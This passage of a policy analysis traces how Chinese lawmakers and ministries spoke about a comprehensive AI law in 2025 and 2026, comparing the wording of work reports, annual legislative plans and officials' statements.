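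The amendment did not end the campaign for a separate law. In June, *Legal Daily* had reported on its front page that several NPC delegates were proposing one, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law*. In December, the same newspaper carried an article urging progress on AI legislation by Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) described this as rekindling the debate. An establishment scholar could therefore still argue for a law in an official newspaper, but this is not evidence that the legislature agreed.

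On balance, the stopgap reading better explains the content of Article 20, while Caixin's reading explains why legislators chose an amendment in 2025. Both could be right if the legislature wanted to put something about AI into law quickly but had not decided what a full statute should contain.

The NPC committees' year-end reports did little to settle the matter. At the end of 2024, the committee for education, science, culture and public health responded to a bill from the delegate Fang Yan and others, who wanted an AI law with stronger protection for state secrets. The committee disclosed the science ministry's framework draft and promised to urge those responsible to work faster. Changhao noted that the 2025 reports had no comparable news. This could mean that the draft had stalled or that officials were not ready to discuss their work, but it was not a refusal. Xinhua's *Minister* (2026)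 reports that in March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, again promised faster research on AI legislation.

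## The 2026 statements and the plans for a comprehensive AI law

### Lou Qinjian on robots

On 4 March 2026, at the briefing before the annual session, Lou Qinjian again discussed AI without mentioning a law on it. He was talking about humanoid robots, which had appeared at the Spring Festival Gala two years in a row. According to CGTN, he said that innovation depended on China controlling its core technologies, and that the country would seek "decisive breakthroughs" in them in the five years to 2030. He also listed what AI runs on, including computing power, fast data transmission and mass storage, in a clip from CCTV+'s *China-NPC Briefing/Sci-tech Innovation* (2026).

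Lou also said that robots would raise new issues in ethics and social governance that "will require joint solutions from the world", according to Tan (2026), in *China Eyes Global Partnership In Humanoid Robots, AI Technology*. This repeated his offer of international cooperation a year earlier.

In a separate answer about the legislature's own work, Lou gave examples of recent laws on competition, foreign trade, public health emergencies and national parks, but did not mention the amended Cybersecurity Law and its new article on AI. As in 2025, the Standing Committee's work report, five days later, is better evidence than this omission.

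### One sentence in the work report

In the report that Zhao Leji presented on 9 March, the NPC Standing Committee (2026) promised to "strengthen legislative research in AI and other fields" (加强人工智能等领域立法研究). A year earlier, the corresponding sentence had also named the digital economy, autonomous driving and several other subjects, but in 2026 AI was the only field named. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, called this "one tiny difference" in otherwise unchanged language.

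The sentence came after a list of 32 bills that the Standing Committee said it would formulate or revise. Two months later, the committee's annual plan scheduled 31 of them for continued or first review and made the other, a revision of the law on maritime court procedure, a preparatory project. The verbs in the work report were therefore an almost perfect guide to the plan, and the report used weaker verbs for AI than for those bills.

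An annex to the report, on the bills that delegates proposed in 2025, lists five proposals for an AI law among those whose subjects the Standing Committee had already "included in a legislative plan". This does not show that an AI bill was due, because the group covers 50 subjects at very different stages. Thirteen of them reached the first-review list in May, and 14, including AI, became preparatory projects. The annual plan does not name the other 23, which include a law on climate change that the five-year plan mentions only as an area for further research. The annual plan also omits a law to promote the digital economy, which officials had been working on since 2024. AI was thus ahead of many of the other subjects that delegates proposed.

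Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, explained the caution to Global Times by saying that AI legislation was a problem for the whole world as well as a new challenge for China, and that it had to balance regulating AI with safeguarding it. Nick Chan, a delegate and lawyer from Hong Kong, said in China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026) that some court cases had indicated that the law should not restrict AI too much. He wanted legislation to consolidate such rulings so that later judgments would be consistent.

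### "Research on legislation" or "research and legislation"?

Justice minister He Rong answered a question from the press on 12 March, after the session had closed. Her ministry plans the government's legislative work and drafts many of its bills, so her answer concerned the stage before a bill reaches the legislature.

English sources give two versions of her promise. In Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), she says China will "accelerate research on legislation" in AI and the low-altitude economy. In *AI Safety in China*, she pledges to "accelerate research and legislation". The second version would commit the ministry to making law as well as studying it.

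The Chinese wording supports Xinhua's version. Caixin reports that the minister said the government would this year 加快研究 ("speed up research on") legislation in AI and other fields. "Research" is the verb here, and "legislation" is its object. She used a firmer verb for airspace management, saying the government would introduce regulations within the year.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, went slightly further in its own report to the March session. It called for advancing AI-related legislation and speeding up work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. AI Safety in China noted that the equivalent 2025 report had referred only briefly to building safety and ethics into AI research and use.

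### A Commission official's article

Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the Legislative Affairs Commission's research office, then published an article on AI legislation in the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society*. On 20 April, MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) described the article as containing new priorities as well as continuity with earlier policy thinking.

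The "tailored approach" in MLex's headline could describe either sector rules or a single law with different duties for different uses. The article is of some interest because Wang is a division chief at the Commission, which will have to revise any AI bill. But a division chief does not set the agenda, and Wang was developing a speech from 2024. The article is better evidence of how the Commission's staff have been thinking about AI than of a decision taken in 2026.

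### Two plans on one day

On 11 May the State Council and the Standing Committee both published their legislative plans for the year. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) opened its English summary with public well-being, including laws on road safety, teachers, social assistance and childcare. Both plans also covered AI, and Legal Daily quoted the two entries side by side:

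- The State Council would "improve AI governance" and speed up (加快推进) "comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) on the healthy development of AI.
- The Standing Committee kept "legislative projects" (立法项目) on the healthy development of AI and other subjects among its preparatory projects, for prompt research and drafting.

The entries have little in common beyond the phrase "healthy development". Only the State Council used the word "comprehensive". Its promise to speed up applies to its own work, while the Standing Committee left the timetable for readings open. These positions are compatible because the State Council can speed up work on a draft before the legislature schedules it.

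Neither body gave the future law a name. In the Standing Committee's plan, most preparatory projects have titles, such as the Telecommunications Law or the Pharmacists Law. AI is listed at the end, in a group of broad subjects that also includes taxation, support for agriculture and online abuse. That wording would allow one AI law, several laws or amendments to existing ones.

Even so, there has been some movement since 2019, when Zhang Yesui described AI legislation as a project for prompt study (抓紧研究). In 2026, the Standing Committee applied the same adverb, 抓紧, to drafting as well as research.

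The table lists these entries alongside those from earlier years. The State Council's entries for 2023 to 2025 are based on Caixin's reporting. For 2023 and 2025, the right-hand column gives the Standing Committee's five-year plan and work report, which show its position in those years.

| Year | State Council's annual plan | Standing Committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lists a draft AI law, to be prepared for review | Five-year plan: may schedule bills on AI's "healthy development" at the appropriate time |
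| 2024 | Lists a draft AI law again | Annual plan: preparatory project |
| 2025 | Drops the draft AI law | Work report: more research on AI legislation |
| 2026 | Will speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI's healthy development; names no draft law | Annual plan: preparatory project, with research and drafting to press ahead |

The State Council changed course twice in four years, while the Standing Committee hardly moved.

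The State Council's 2026 entry is also hard to compare with its earlier ones. "Speed up" and "comprehensive" are stronger words than a bare listing, but the entry does not name a particular draft law to be sent to the legislature, as the 2023 and 2024 entries did. The State Council used more definite language for other bills in 2026, including a cybercrime law that is now roughly where the AI law was in 2023. According to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), the State Council would submit a draft amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law and was preparing to submit a draft law against cybercrime.

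In a second part of its entry, which received less attention, the State Council promised faster legislation on major uses of AI and on what all AI systems need, including data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and secure supply chains. It therefore planned to work on narrower rules alongside the comprehensive legislation.

techieray (2026), in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, a newsletter on AI regulation, reports that the Party's Central Committee approved the cabinet's plan. The Standing Committee can also move faster than its own list suggests. After the bills for first review, a general paragraph in its plan allows it to schedule other bills needed to carry out the Party's decisions. An AI bill would easily fit one of the purposes mentioned there, which is to develop "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth led by advanced technology.

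### The briefing of 27 May

Officials from both sides of this process appeared together on 27 May at a press conference on the rule of law under the new five-year economic plan. Huang Wei, a deputy head of the Legislative Affairs Commission, presented the Standing Committee's programme. It listed 19 bills for first review and 15 for continued review, three of which the full NPC had already passed in March, according to GMT8 Press' *The 2026 legislative work plan, including the drafting of financial laws* (2026).

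Huang went through the bills by theme, from finance to the environment, and press accounts do not report any mention of AI. This is unsurprising, because she kept closely to the plan's passage on bills up for review, which does not include AI. She also said that the Standing Committee had completed 58 of the 79 bills in the top class of its five-year plan, or 73.4%. AI has no number in that plan, so it does not affect the figure. Xinhua reported that work on the next legislature's five-year plan will start in 2027, so an AI bill that is not ready by then can be considered for a numbered place in the new plan.

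Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, was the official who raised AI. According to CCTV News, Wu said the government would 加快研究推进 (roughly "speed up research on, and advance") comprehensive legislation on AI's healthy development. The corresponding words in the cabinet's plan of 11 May were 加快推进, without "research" (研究). Wu's version is a little weaker, and a reader could take it as a hint that the drafters still had basic questions to settle.

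It may equally be the ministry's habit, and one inserted verb is not enough to show that the government had retreated within two weeks. Wu's remark went further than He Rong's in March because it added both "advance" and "comprehensive". MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) read the briefing as a sign of greater effort, noting that the Supreme People's Court was also putting rules for judging AI-related cases on its agenda. Courts could use such rules to settle some disputes before any statute is passed.

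### The planning ministry speaks of an "AI Law"

The NDRC used the strongest wording of the year at its press conference on 31 July. Its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said it would "speed up the legislative process for the AI law" (人工智能法), according to Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). Jiang referred to a law, whereas officials in the spring had spoken of "legislation" on AI or on its healthy development.

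Some of the coverage made this look more official than it was. *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT Home, put "Artificial Intelligence Law" in the double angle brackets that Chinese uses for titles, as if a text by that name already existed. Securities Times did not use them. Jiang was speaking at a press conference, so the brackets show only how an editor understood the remark.

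Jiang's statement was mostly about growth, and the law was a small part of it. He said that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had released open-source models with around a trillion parameters, and that users had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. His plans started with research, followed by pilot bases for testing applications. The law came last, with support for new AI companies and a "dynamic balance" between development and safety. He also wanted systems to monitor risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies, as well as a response to AI's effects on jobs.

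On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the department for innovation and high technology, described the legislation in more detail. Wang said, according to Caixin, that the government would sum up China's experience of governing AI and speed up "basic, comprehensive" (基础性综合性) legislation. This legislation would form the "four beams and eight pillars" of the legal system for AI, a common official expression for the main frame of a structure.

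The word "basic" was new, and it suggests a law that sets out principles and responsibilities and leaves the detail to other rules. Lou had used the same word in March to describe the Private Economy Promotion Law, which contained few new obligations. If officials plan something similar for AI, the law could cover a comprehensive range of subjects but place few direct obligations on companies.

Wang also promised faster rules on data, computing power, algorithms and major uses, repeating the cabinet's May plan almost word for word. Wang added safety standards and ethical guidelines covering AI systems from development to retirement.

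Neither official gave a date for a draft or for its submission to the legislature. The best-known text that autumn was an unofficial AI law proposed by Zhejiang University, which Caixin reported on in October. Chinese academics can influence drafters with such proposals, but the proposals have no formal status in the legislative process.

### Sector rules first, or a framework now

In March, AI Safety in China concluded that the work report did not suggest a comprehensive AI law was imminent. Concordia AI thought China was more likely to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as it had with the Cybersecurity Law, and said the detailed legislative plans would be a better signal. When the plans came out in May, the Standing Committee's entry supported Concordia AI's forecast. The State Council's entry complicated it by using the word "comprehensive", which the State Council would have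 had little reason to write if it expected only scattered amendments.

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' law institute, told Legal Daily in July that China should legislate field by field and enact a unified AI law once the time was ripe. Zhi argued that China already had practice with short, quick laws aimed at particular problems. AI's uses also differ so much between industries, in Zhi's view, that rules for each can be more precise, while a law that tries to cover everything may end up as vague principles. Zhi added that court rulings and local experiments could meanwhile supply tested material for a national law.

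Zhi would wait until lawmakers understood how AI develops, how industries use it, and how well existing rules and regulators work. It is sensible to learn these things before writing detailed duties, but it is unclear when lawmakers would know enough to proceed. AI changes so quickly that an official could say at almost any time that lawmakers did not yet understand how it develops.

Some of Zhi's own proposals also support the case for a statute. He wanted the requirements for registering algorithms and assessing their safety, which ministry rules now set, to be set at a higher legal level. He also wanted liability divided clearly among AI developers, suppliers and users. Amendments could do some of this, but it is difficult to settle liability for all industries by dealing with each one separately.

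In the same interview, Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, said the legislation should concentrate on a framework. It would identify the social values and interests that everyone in the industry must consider, and set out which bodies decide which questions and by what procedure. Lawmakers could write such a law without first understanding every use of AI, because it would mainly distribute the authority to make later rules. But the law would have the vagueness that Zhi warned about, and companies would have to wait for the later rules to learn what they had to do.

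The statements after March give some support to the view that the outlook had changed. Ministries and legislatures use different stock phrases, so it is fairest to compare each institution's statements with its own earlier ones. The NDRC spoke of advancing "AI-related legislation" in March, then of speeding up an "AI law" in July and "basic, comprehensive" legislation in November. The justice ministry's wording changed less, from researching legislation to researching and advancing a comprehensive version. The State Council had dropped its draft AI law in 2025 but took up the subject again in broader terms. Because all three moved in the same direction, the change is harder to dismiss as loose wording than any single remark would be.

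But all three are on the government side, and the cabinet's earlier draft law never reached a reading. The November statement is also closer to Zhi's position than it first appears, because Wang Ruomeng promised comprehensive legislation and sector rules together without saying which would come first. By then the government had made clear that it wanted a general AI law of some kind, which had been in doubt a year earlier. The legislature had not yet said when it would consider one.
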